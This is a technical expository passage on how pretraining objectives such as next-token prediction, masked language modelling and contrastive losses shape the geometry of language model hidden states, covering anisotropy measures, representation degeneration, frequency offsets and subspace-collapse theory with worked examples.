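# How the Pretraining Objective Shapes the Geometry of Language Model Representations

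## Background: objectives, hidden states and measures of geometry

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It first replaces each piece of text with a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers), then computes with these vectors. Their geometry is how they are arranged in space, including whether they spread over all directions or crowd into a few, and whether texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ethayarajh found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that the vectors of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) are both unevenly spread, and that in GPT-2's last layer the vectors of two random words point in nearly the same direction. Researchers call uneven spread over directions *anisotropy*, and its absence *isotropy*.

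One suspected cause is the pretraining objective, the loss (or error score) that a model learns to minimize on raw text before it is adapted to a task. Some models learn by predicting the next word, some by filling in missing words, and some by distinguishing matching pairs of texts from non-matching ones. Researchers don't yet know how much of the geometry results from this choice.

### From tokens to a prediction

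Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for it. A tokenizer first splits text into units called tokens. Real tokenizers work with word fragments, but if we treat each word as one token and drop the full stop, the paper's example sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie", has seven tokens.

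A *hidden state* is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. To get a token's first hidden state, the model looks up the token in an embedding table, which has one learned vector per vocabulary entry, and adds a second vector for the token's position.

Each layer then adds something to each hidden state. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025),

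$$h^{(i+1)} = h^{(i)} + F^{(i)}(h^{(i)}),$$

where $F^{(i)}$ is a learned block with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. From the hidden state at "pie" the model computes a query vector $q$, and from every position $t$ that "pie" may draw on it computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It scores each position by $q \cdot k_t$, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weighted average of the values, after one more linear map, goes into the hidden state of "pie". In this way the vector for "pie" can come to reflect that the pie is an apple pie. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position by itself.

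All of this is addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, stress: the last hidden state is the token's first embedding plus every vector that some block added along the way. So if a block adds nearly the same vector at every position, all hidden states share a *common offset*, and the whole cloud moves away from the origin. Layer normalization is another possible source. This operation recentres and rescales a vector by the mean and standard deviation of its own coordinates, multiplies it by a learned scale, and adds a learned vector that is the same for every token. (RMSNorm, a cheaper variant in models such as Llama 2, omits both the recentring and the added vector.)

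To predict, the model uses the *unembedding matrix*, a table with one output vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$. It multiplies the last hidden state $h$ with each output vector and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{v} \exp(u_v \cdot h)}.$$

Some models reuse the embedding table as the unembedding matrix ("tied" weights), while others learn two separate tables. BERT has a small extra learned layer between the last hidden state and the unembedding matrix, so the vectors people usually measure in BERT are one step further from the prediction than those in GPT-2.

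### Three losses on one sentence

*Causal language modelling* (CLM), the objective of the GPT models, is next-token prediction. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write it as

$$L_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

In the example sentence, the model predicts "grandma" from "My", then "makes" from "My grandma", and so on up to "pie" from the six words before it. A start-of-text marker lets it predict "My" as well, so the sentence yields seven predictions. If the model gives "pie" a probability of 0.5, that prediction contributes about 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it contributes about 0.11. The model uses the hidden state at each word to predict the next one, so it predicts "pie" from the hidden state at "apple".

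*Masked language modelling* (MLM), the objective of BERT, hides a random set $M$ of positions and trains the model to restore them. With $\tilde{x}$ for the sequence after placeholders have replaced the hidden tokens,

$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Suppose we randomly mask positions 2 and 6 of "My grandma makes the best apple pie". The model receives "My ___ makes the best ___ pie", and the loss has one term for "grandma", one for "apple" and none for the five visible words. The model predicts each missing word from the visible words on both sides of the gap, but not from the other missing word. The vector at each gap has to predict the token at that same position, not the next token as in CLM. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried masking probabilities from 20% to 50%. At 40%, a seven-token sentence gives 2.8 predictions on average, compared with seven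 under CLM.

A *contrastive objective* pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes non-matching pairs apart. Its commonest form, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which sets a multiple-choice problem: pick the one matching sample out of $N$, where the other $N-1$ are random. In the version that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) writes out, the loss for a vector $u$ with partner $v_0$ and non-matching vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ is

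$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_0)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp(\cos(u, v_i)/\tau)},$$

averaged over the data. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in cosine count.

This loss requires a matching pair of vectors for each sentence. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) creates the pair by running the same sentence through the model twice with dropout, which randomly zeroes a tenth of certain internal values, so the two vectors differ slightly. The other sentences in the training batch serve as non-matches. The loss applies once per sentence, to a single vector that represents all seven words, and the model predicts no tokens.

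Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, the two copies of the pie sentence have cosine 0.9, and two unrelated sentences have cosines 0.5 and 0.1 with it. The InfoNCE loss is then 0.50. If both unrelated sentences had cosine 0 with the pie sentence, the loss would fall to 0.29. If all three cosines were 0.9, it would be 1.10, the same as guessing at random among the three candidates. InfoNCE therefore acts directly on the angles between representations, whereas CLM and MLM act on the last hidden state through its products with the output vectors. Gao and colleagues started from BERT and RoBERTa, which had already been trained with MLM. Contrastive text models have often been trained on two objectives in this way, which complicates later comparisons.

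### The attention mask changes with the loss

The *attention mask* determines which positions a token can attend to. A bidirectional mask allows all positions. A causal mask allows position $t$ to attend to position $s$ only if $s \le t$. For every other pair, the model sets the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. In the example, "best" attends to the first five words, including itself, under a causal mask and to all seven under a bidirectional mask. Masking in MLM is a separate operation that alters the input text.

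CLM normally uses a causal mask, because with a bidirectional one the model could predict the "pie" after "apple" by copying it from the input, which would make the task trivial. MLM normally uses a bidirectional mask, so that the model can use the words after a gap to help fill it. A CLM model and an MLM model therefore usually differ in both objective and attention mask. Phuong and Hutter call the mask the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT, and it constrains the hidden states whatever the loss. Under a causal mask, for instance, "My" at the start of a text gets the same hidden state no matter what comes after it.

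Even careful experiments can confound the attention mask with the loss. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Their main comparison matched architecture, size and data, including the order of the samples, but the attention mask still changed with the loss. The MLM models did better on most tasks, which the researchers attributed to bidirectional attention during pretraining. They may well be right, but the difference in loss could also explain the result.

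### Measuring spread

Take $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $d$ dimensions, say the hidden states of random tokens at one layer. The commonest measure of anisotropy is the *average cosine similarity*,

$$\frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{|x_i|\,|x_j|}.$$

Researchers usually read 0 as an even spread and 1 as all vectors pointing the same way. Some papers call this quantity self-similarity, a term that Ethayarajh reserves for one word across different contexts. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) report one minus its absolute value, so high scores mean an even spread. They also used 250,000 random pairs, where earlier work used as few as 1,000. They found much less anisotropy by this measure and suspect that sampling noise explains the difference.

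The deeper trouble is that the average cosine mixes up two properties. Let every vector be a common offset $m$ plus independent noise with mean zero and total variance $s^2$. The noise cancels in the average product of two different vectors, which leaves $|m|^2$. The average squared length is $|m|^2 + s^2$. In many dimensions the lengths barely vary, so

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + s^2}.$$

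With $|m|^2 = 3$ and $s^2 = 1$, the average cosine is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, which looks strongly anisotropic. Subtracting the mean from every vector reduces the average cosine to 0 without changing the spread of the points around their centre. Offsets in real models can be large. Rudman and colleagues found entries between −32 and 198 in the mean vector of GPT-2's representations.

Average cosine similarity can also miss unevenness. If all the points lie on one line through the origin, half on each side, pairs on the same side have cosine 1 and pairs on opposite sides have cosine −1. The average is about 0, which is also the value for points spread evenly through a ball centered on the origin, so the line counts as equally isotropic.

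Other measures look at the spread around the mean. Subtract the mean, stack the vectors into a matrix, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values; each $\sigma_k^2$ is proportional to the variance along one principal direction. The simplest summary is the *share of variance in the top direction*, which Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, use as their anisotropy score:

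$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

*Effective rank* takes in the whole list of singular values. It is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ directions share the spread equally and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly $k$. Papers compute effective rank differently, and their values are comparable only if the methods match. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses mean-centred data, as here. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) replaces the singular values with eigenvalues, which for a covariance matrix are the variances $\sigma_k^2$. This choice can change the result substantially. For a centred cloud in 100 dimensions with 99% of its variance on one line and the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other 99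 directions, the effective rank is about 1.1 from the variances and about 20 from the singular values. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) divides the effective rank by its largest possible value and applies the measure mainly to the unembedding matrix rather than to hidden states.

Rudman and colleagues designed *IsoScore* to depend on the covariance alone. Write $\lambda$ for the list of variances along the $d$ principal directions and $\hat\lambda$ for the same list rescaled to length $\sqrt d$. The first step measures how far $\hat\lambda$ lies from a list of ones, which would be a perfectly even spread:

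$$\delta = \frac{|\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}|}{\sqrt{2(d - \sqrt d)}}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{\big(d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt d)\big)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}.$$

The IsoScore formula simplifies to $(P - 1)/(d - 1)$, where $P = (\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$ is the participation ratio. The participation ratio is another count of the directions in use, and it never exceeds the variance-based effective rank. IsoScore is thus closely related to effective rank, but on a scale from 0 (a line) to 1 (a ball).

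*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates one would need to describe the cloud locally, even if it curves. One estimator uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of points whose ratio $r_2/r_1$ is at most $\mu$, the dimension is

$$D = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}.$$

If a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, the estimated intrinsic dimension is $D = \log 4/\log 2 = 2$. Points on a circle have intrinsic dimension 1 but effective rank 2. Stretching a cloud of points hardly changes its estimated intrinsic dimension. Rudman and colleagues took three two-dimensional clouds with variance ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 75:1 between the axes. A related estimator returned 2.0 for all three, while IsoScore implied that about 2.0, 1.6 and 1.03 dimensions were in use.

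Finally, *uniformity* scores how evenly vectors cover the sphere once each has length 1. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, define it over random pairs as

$$\log \, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \exp\big(-t\,|x - y|^2\big),$$

usually with $t = 2$. Lower is more even. They chose the exponential because any distribution with mean zero minimizes the average product of two unit vectors, the line included, whereas only the truly even distribution minimizes this score.

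The toy clouds show how much the measures can diverge. The values below are for a large sample in 100 dimensions. The noise is even in the first two columns, and effective rank and top share are computed after centring.

| Measure | Offset plus noise (3 and 1) | Same cloud, mean subtracted | Centred cloud on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Share in top direction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
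| Effective rank | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Uniformity ($t = 2$) | −1.0 | −3.9 | −0.7 |

Average cosine detects only the offset, while the four measures below it detect only the line. Uniformity responds to both, so a poor score could come from either. Without centring, the effective rank of the first cloud falls from 100 to about 76 when computed from singular values, or to 5.5 when computed from variances. A claim that one objective gives "more anisotropic" vectors than another therefore means little unless we know which measure was used and whether the vectors were centred.

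### Measuring meaning

None of these numbers depends on what the texts mean, so researchers also use *semantic similarity tests*. People rate how close two sentences are in meaning, the model supplies a vector for each sentence (often the mean of its hidden states), and the score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. Gao and colleagues report an average of 76.3% over seven such tests for their version without labelled data. Because rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs, a model whose cosines all lie between 0.95 and 0.99 could still score perfectly. A model that gave every sentence a random direction would have excellent uniformity but a score near zero. In *probing*, researchers freeze the model and train a linear classifier on its hidden states to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. The premise is that if the classifier succeeds, the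 hidden states already encoded the property. Because the classifier learns its own weights and constant, it can cancel an offset or undo a stretch that would distort cosines, so it may detect information that a similarity test misses.

### The causal question

BERT and GPT-2 differ in loss, attention mask, training data, and where they apply layer normalization, so a difference in their geometry is weak evidence about the effect of the loss alone. Researchers have proposed several other causes. Kulkarni and colleagues list self-attention itself, the AdamW optimizer, and skewed word frequencies, which let the most common words dominate the training updates.

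In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings through training and measured each one's distance from its average position. In the CLM families Pythia and SmolLM2, more frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, an MLM family, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. The objective may explain this difference, but its effect is hard to isolate because EuroBERT's developers also balanced the training data across languages, which could by itself weaken the effect of frequency. Bernas and colleagues offer both explanations.

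Isolating the effect of the objective requires changing only the loss while keeping the architecture, attention mask, optimizer, data and training settings fixed. This comparison would show how much the measures of spread change, and whether the match between closeness and meaning changes with them. The reverse comparison, which varies these other factors and keeps the loss fixed, is just as important. If they can change the geometry as much as the loss does, a difference between two released models may not come from their objectives at all.

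## Theory: what next-token prediction rewards

Causal language modelling shapes the last hidden states only through their dot products with the output vectors. The gradients of the loss show exactly how training moves both.

### The gradient for one output vector

Take one position with last hidden state $h$ and target token $y$. With the softmax formula for $p(w)$, the loss at this position is

$$\ell = -u_y \cdot h + \log \sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h).$$

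Now differentiate with respect to one output vector $u_w$. The first term gives $-h$ if $w$ is the target and nothing otherwise. The second gives $h$ times $\exp(u_w \cdot h)/\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h)$, which is just $p(w)$. Together,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_w} = \big(p(w) - \mathbf{1}[w = y]\big)\, h,$$

where the bracket term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the target's output vector moves towards $h$ and all the others move away from it.

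Suppose the model reads "My grandma makes the best apple" and gives "pie", the correct next token, a probability of 0.5 and "cake" 0.3. With learning rate $\eta$, the output vector for "pie" moves by $+0.5\,\eta h$, the vector for "cake" moves by $-0.3\,\eta h$, and the vectors for all other tokens move by a combined $-0.2\,\eta h$. These moves always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one and exactly one token is the target. Plain gradient descent with untied weights therefore never moves the average output vector.

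### Rare tokens and the narrow cone

If a token $w$ is almost never the target, almost all of its updates move its output vector away from the hidden states. Over many positions $i$, these updates add up to $-\eta \sum_i p_i(w)\, h_i$. They mostly cancel if the hidden states point evenly in all directions, but they accumulate along $-m$ if the hidden states share a common offset $m$. Rare tokens then drift as a group because they all get similar updates.

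Gao, He and colleagues (2019) named this drift in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a translation transformer with tied weights on English and German and found that its word vectors lay in a narrow cone, with a positive cosine between almost any two of them. An LSTM, an older kind of network without self-attention, gave similar results. But the output vectors of a small handwritten-digit classifier, which also ends in a softmax, were spread around the origin. The classifier's ten classes are all common, which fits the idea that rarity matters, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

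They then proved what happens to a token that never occurs. With everything else fixed, the loss depends on its vector $u$ only through

$$\sum_i \log\big(\exp(u \cdot h_i) + C_i\big),$$

where $C_i$ collects the terms of all other tokens. The sum is smallest when every product $u \cdot h_i$ goes to minus infinity. This is possible if some direction has a negative product with every hidden state, and such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region around them) doesn't contain the origin. For the two hidden states $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, any direction within 45 degrees of $(-1, 0)$ works, so all unused tokens head off into the same wedge. Add a third hidden state at $(-1, 0)$ and the hull contains the origin. The pushes now balance, and an unused token comes to rest at a finite point.

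A further theorem extends this to tokens that are merely rare. If a token appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of the sentences, its best vector lies within a squared distance of

$$\frac{4 \varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha + \beta)}$$

of the best vector for the remaining sentences alone. Here $\alpha$ measures how sharply curved the loss on those remaining sentences is, while $B$ and $\beta$ bound the size and the non-convexity of the loss on the sentences with the token. With all three set to 1, a token in 1% of sentences ends up within about 0.2. Two rare tokens are both absent from most of the same sentences, so their best vectors are close together.

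Gao, He and colleagues point to layer normalization as a reason the hull would exclude the origin in practice. Layer normalization outputs $h = g \odot z + b$, where the coordinates of $z$ sum to zero, $g$ is the learned scale and $b$ is the learned added vector. The dot product of $h$ with the direction whose coordinates are $1/g_k$ is $\sum_k z_k + \sum_k b_k/g_k = \sum_k b_k/g_k$, which is the same for every hidden state. Unless that number is zero, either this direction or its opposite has a negative dot product with every hidden state.

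The argument is correct, but the drift along this direction could be very slow, because the constant could be tiny next to the length of the hidden states. The argument also doesn't cover models with RMSNorm, which lacks the operations it relies on. The push is proportional to $p(w)$, so it weakens as it lowers that probability. For a single fixed hidden state, the score of an unused token falls with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop of 2.3 takes ten times as long.

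The zero-sum rule also prevents the gradient from moving the mean of the output vectors, but the gradient can still produce a high average cosine. If 100 output vectors lie on a line, with 90 rare ones at $-1$ and 10 frequent ones at $+9$, their mean is zero, yet their average cosine is 0.64 because most of them point the same way. But in this toy case 18% of the pairs have cosine $-1$, whereas Gao, He and colleagues found positive cosines almost everywhere, so something else must have moved the mean. Tied weights are one possible cause, because each vector then also receives gradients as an input. The Adam optimizer is another, because it rescales the updates so they no longer sum to zero.

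*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) describes the result as a shift of all the representations together. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), Biś et al. attribute the shift to repeated updates of rare and unused tokens in one consistent direction, and find that subtracting the mean leaves the representations almost perfectly isotropic. If so, the "narrow cone" is mainly an offset that all the representations share.

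Low next-token loss doesn't require the cone either. Gao, He and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors, and the vectors spread out around the origin. Prediction improved slightly, with their best language model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) falling from 52.0 to 50.0 on WikiText-2, a small Wikipedia corpus. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty can't rule out degeneration under all conditions.

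Rare tokens cannot be the whole cause of anisotropy either. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, and so have no rare word fragments. These models were at least as anisotropic as models that use word fragments.

### The loss never compares two contexts

The gradient for the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \sum_v p(v)\, u_v - u_y.$$

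A step against this gradient moves $h$ towards the target's output vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. The formula contains no other hidden state, so next-token prediction contrasts a context only with vocabulary items, whereas InfoNCE pushes non-matching sentences apart. Two contexts that call for different predictions need different hidden states, but the loss does not reward separating them further than those predictions require.

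The next-token loss does not determine the angles between hidden states. If we triple the first coordinate of every final-layer hidden state and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by three, every product $u_w \cdot h$ stays the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. But the hidden states $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with cosine 0, become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with cosine 0.8. Any invertible linear map of the hidden states also leaves the loss unchanged if we apply its inverse transpose to the output vectors. For this reason, *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) evaluates trained embeddings by their predictions.

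Many solutions can predict the next token equally well but differ in average cosine or effective rank. A claim that next-token prediction "produces" a certain value of either therefore always depends on something besides the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, the optimizer or the initial weights. These factors determine which solution training reaches.

### A shared component as a word-frequency bias

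A common offset in the hidden states, unlike a stretch, does change the predictions. Write $h = z + b$, with $b$ the same in every context. Then

$$p(w) \propto \exp(u_w \cdot b)\, \exp(u_w \cdot z).$$

The first factor doesn't depend on the context. If $u_w \cdot b$ is 4.6 higher for "the" than for "grandma", the offset multiplies the probability of "the" relative to "grandma" by about 100 in every context. A model with no information about the context would do best by predicting each word at its frequency in the corpus, so the loss rewards an offset whose products with the output vectors follow log frequency.

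In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found such an offset in the vector that the final layer normalization adds. In the smallest GPT-2, the dot product of this vector with a word's output vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. They also deleted the vector and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means identical) to measure how far the model's average prediction lay from the corpus frequencies.

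| Model | With the added vector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The effect nearly vanishes in the two largest GPT-2 models, although they match the corpus frequencies just as well. Their frequency information must come mostly from somewhere else. The loss rewards a frequency bias regardless of where the network stores it, so the importance of this offset can vary a lot even within one family of models trained on the same objective.

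BERT shows the same effect under masked prediction, so a frequency offset is not specific to next-token prediction. BERT also has a bias term for each vocabulary token, the obvious place to store frequencies, but deleting these terms made little difference (0.23 against 0.20 in the base model).

The offset also accounts for some of the anisotropy among output vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the offset's direction from BERT base's output vectors, the average cosine between those vectors fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Before the final normalization adds the offset, BERT's hidden states are almost perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Measuring hidden states just before or just after this step can therefore give different common offsets.

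### Where training would end: contexts with the same possible next tokens

The gradient gives the direction of each training step but not where training ends. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives the end point for an idealized model. The analysis describes a training text by its $m$ distinct contexts and how often each token follows each of them. The tokens that follow a context at least once are its possible next tokens. A lookup table replaces the network, so every context $j$ has its own freely adjustable hidden state $h_j$. The score of token $w$ after context $j$ is $u_w \cdot h_j$, as in a real model. This is the *log-bilinear model*, whose scores are linear in the output vectors and linear in the hidden states.

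If the output vectors form a matrix $W$ and the hidden states form a matrix $H$, the scores (logits) form a matrix $L = WH$, with a row per token and a column per context. Training minimizes the next-token loss plus a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(|W|^2 + |H|^2)$, and Zhao, Behnia and colleagues let $\lambda$ go to zero as a stand-in for ever longer training. The next-token loss can't fall below the entropy of the data, which it reaches when every predicted probability equals the share of times that token followed that context in the data.

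To get there, the scores have to do two jobs. Among the possible next tokens of a context, the score differences have to match the recorded shares,

$$(u_z - u_{z'}) \cdot h_j = \log \frac{\hat p_{j,z}}{\hat p_{j,z'}},$$

which is a finite number. A token that never follows the context needs probability zero, so its score has to fall behind without limit. The solution therefore splits into

$$L \approx L^{\text{in}} + R \cdot L^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty.$$

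The sparse part $L^{\text{in}}$ stores the frequencies and is nonzero only for possible next tokens. The low-rank part $L^{\text{mm}}$ does not depend on the frequencies. It gives all the possible next tokens of a context the same score and every other token a score at least 1 lower. Of all matrices that do this, it has the smallest sum of singular values, which favours using few directions. This preference comes from the penalty on $W$ and $H$.

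As $R$ grows, the low-rank part dominates. The hidden states of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ between contexts. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this *subspace collapse*. The frequencies are still encoded in a separate subspace, where the scores stay finite.

A small example shows how much training this takes. Suppose two contexts both allow tokens 1 and 2 out of four, one at 50:50 and the other at 90:10. The first context's score column is $R\,(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The second's is that column plus $(1.1, -1.1, 0, 0)$, because a 90:10 split requires the two allowed scores to differ by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. At $R = 1$ the cosine between the columns is 0.54. At $R = 5$ it is 0.95, and an allowed token in the 50:50 context is about 150 times as likely as an excluded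 one. At $R = 20$ the cosine is 0.997, but that ratio is nearly 500 million.

Computing $L^{\text{mm}}$ is expensive, so they also propose a shortcut. Give each context a column with 1 for every possible next token and 0 for the rest, then subtract the column's mean. The cosines between these columns approximate the cosines between hidden states. With four tokens:

| Possible next tokens | Centred column | Cosine with the first context |
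|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 |
| {1, 2}, other frequencies | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 |
| {3, 4} | (−½, −½, ½, ½) | −1 |
| {1, 3} | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0 |

For these four contexts the shortcut passes their test for being the exact solution. The cosine of $-1$ comes from the tiny vocabulary, though. For two contexts with $a$ and $b$ possible next tokens, $c$ of them shared, and a vocabulary of size $V$, the shortcut gives

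$$\cos = \frac{c - ab/V}{\sqrt{a(1 - a/V)\, b(1 - b/V)}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 possible next tokens per context, two contexts that share no next tokens have a cosine of $-0.002$, and two that share half of them have a cosine of about 0.5.

The formula also predicts that hidden states will be less spread out if all contexts share some likely next tokens. If 20 of those 100 next tokens were common to every context, such as the comma and "and", every pair of hidden states would have a cosine of at least about 0.2. The hidden states would share an offset that favours tokens which can follow almost anything, much like the frequency bias above.

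In this theory, two hidden states are close if the same words can come next. Texts with close hidden states often have similar meanings, but "My grandma loves apple" and "My grandma hates apple" have opposite meanings and much the same continuations.

### The TinyStories check and the follow-up

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They selected frequent five-word contexts, which left about 400 distinct ones and a vocabulary of 104 tokens. They then trained a four-layer transformer with 128-dimensional hidden states until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The pattern of cosines between the transformer's hidden states closely resembled the patterns from the log-bilinear model and those computed from the data alone. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly.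 She" had similar hidden states, and words with the same grammatical role, such as "go", "eat" and "sing", had similar output vectors.

They also trained a 12-layer transformer on 100 stories with six-token contexts and a vocabulary of 128, where only the shortcut was feasible. Representations of contexts with identical next-token sets again aligned, and those of contexts with disjoint sets had low cosine similarity. Both experiments show that a real transformer can reach the predicted geometry, but they were set up to meet the theory's assumptions, so they can't show that ordinary training produces it.

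To study how broader concepts arise, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, decompose the matrix of centred columns into principal components and call each component a concept. The four-token example has two components. One separates tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4, with singular value 1.73, and the other separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, with singular value 1. In a toy dataset of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the largest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

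The model learns larger components first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved, for a squared-error loss and small starting values, that a component with singular value $\sigma$ appears at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the second concept in the four-token example would take 1.7 times as long to appear as the first. They did not prove this for cross-entropy, but a two-layer transformer trained on the toy sentences followed the same order, separating animals from plants by epoch 20 and learning finer distinctions between epochs 40 and 200.

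On more natural text, most single components had no clear meaning. Recognizable groups such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names appeared only when the researchers sorted words by the signs of the top five to seven components together. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2, but they decomposed the model's own output vectors because the full matrix of contexts was impractical to compute. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the model's geometry contains semantic groups, but not whether the next-token sets predict them.

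### How far the assumptions hold

The least realistic assumption is that the model is trained to the entropy bound. In an ordinary corpus, almost every long context occurs only once, with a single next token. To reach the bound, the model would have to give that token a probability of 1, which amounts to memorizing the text. The shortcut would then give any two contexts a cosine of 1 if the same token followed both, and about 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues accept that current models don't reach this regime, and suggest that longer training could make it more relevant.

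Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, studied models well short of full collapse. They trained causal models on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, hidden states of 64 to 1,024 dimensions and at most ten passes over the data. They grouped the last hidden states by the token that came next. With larger models and longer training, the states within a group moved closer together relative to the distance between groups, and the group averages spread more evenly over the sphere. But the output vectors did not line up better with their groups' averages, as full collapse would require. Next-token training thus seems to move real models only part of the way toward collapse. Wu and Papyan subtracted the overall mean before measuring the spread of the averages, so the averages could spread more evenly and still share a large common offset.

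Treating the hidden states as free is a strong idealization, because a transformer computes the vectors for "the best apple" and "the best cherry" with the same weights and can't adjust one without affecting the other. The lookup table also has no layers, attention or attention mask, so the theory can't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and BERT comes from their masks.

The theorems also require hidden states to have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. With too few dimensions, the model can't represent every component, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that it keeps the largest ones. The results of a small synthetic experiment with squared error were consistent with this. For cross-entropy, *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* calls it an open question whether gradient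 training from a random start leads to accurate prediction when there are too few dimensions, and studies this question for single-token contexts.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that in ten models, the directions in which the output vectors vary least affect predictions more than that small variation suggests. The few tokens that are plausible in a given context often differ along these directions. Measures like effective rank and average cosine give most weight to the directions with the most variation, so they can miss geometry that strongly affects the loss.

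A newer result by Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, does without the requirement on dimensions. Let $\Gamma$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the contexts in which two tokens occur (0 if the contexts have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap), and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's prediction error. Under regularity conditions,

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(v, w)} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-C |u_v - u_w|^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\min(p(v), p(w))}},$$

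with a matching lower bound. Tokens with close output vectors therefore occur in similar contexts, provided that prediction is accurate and neither token is too rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the error term is 0.1 for two tokens that each make up 1% of the text. For tokens that make up 0.01%, it is 1, and the bound is empty. In a simulation, Wang found a rank correlation of 0.79 between distances and differences in context.

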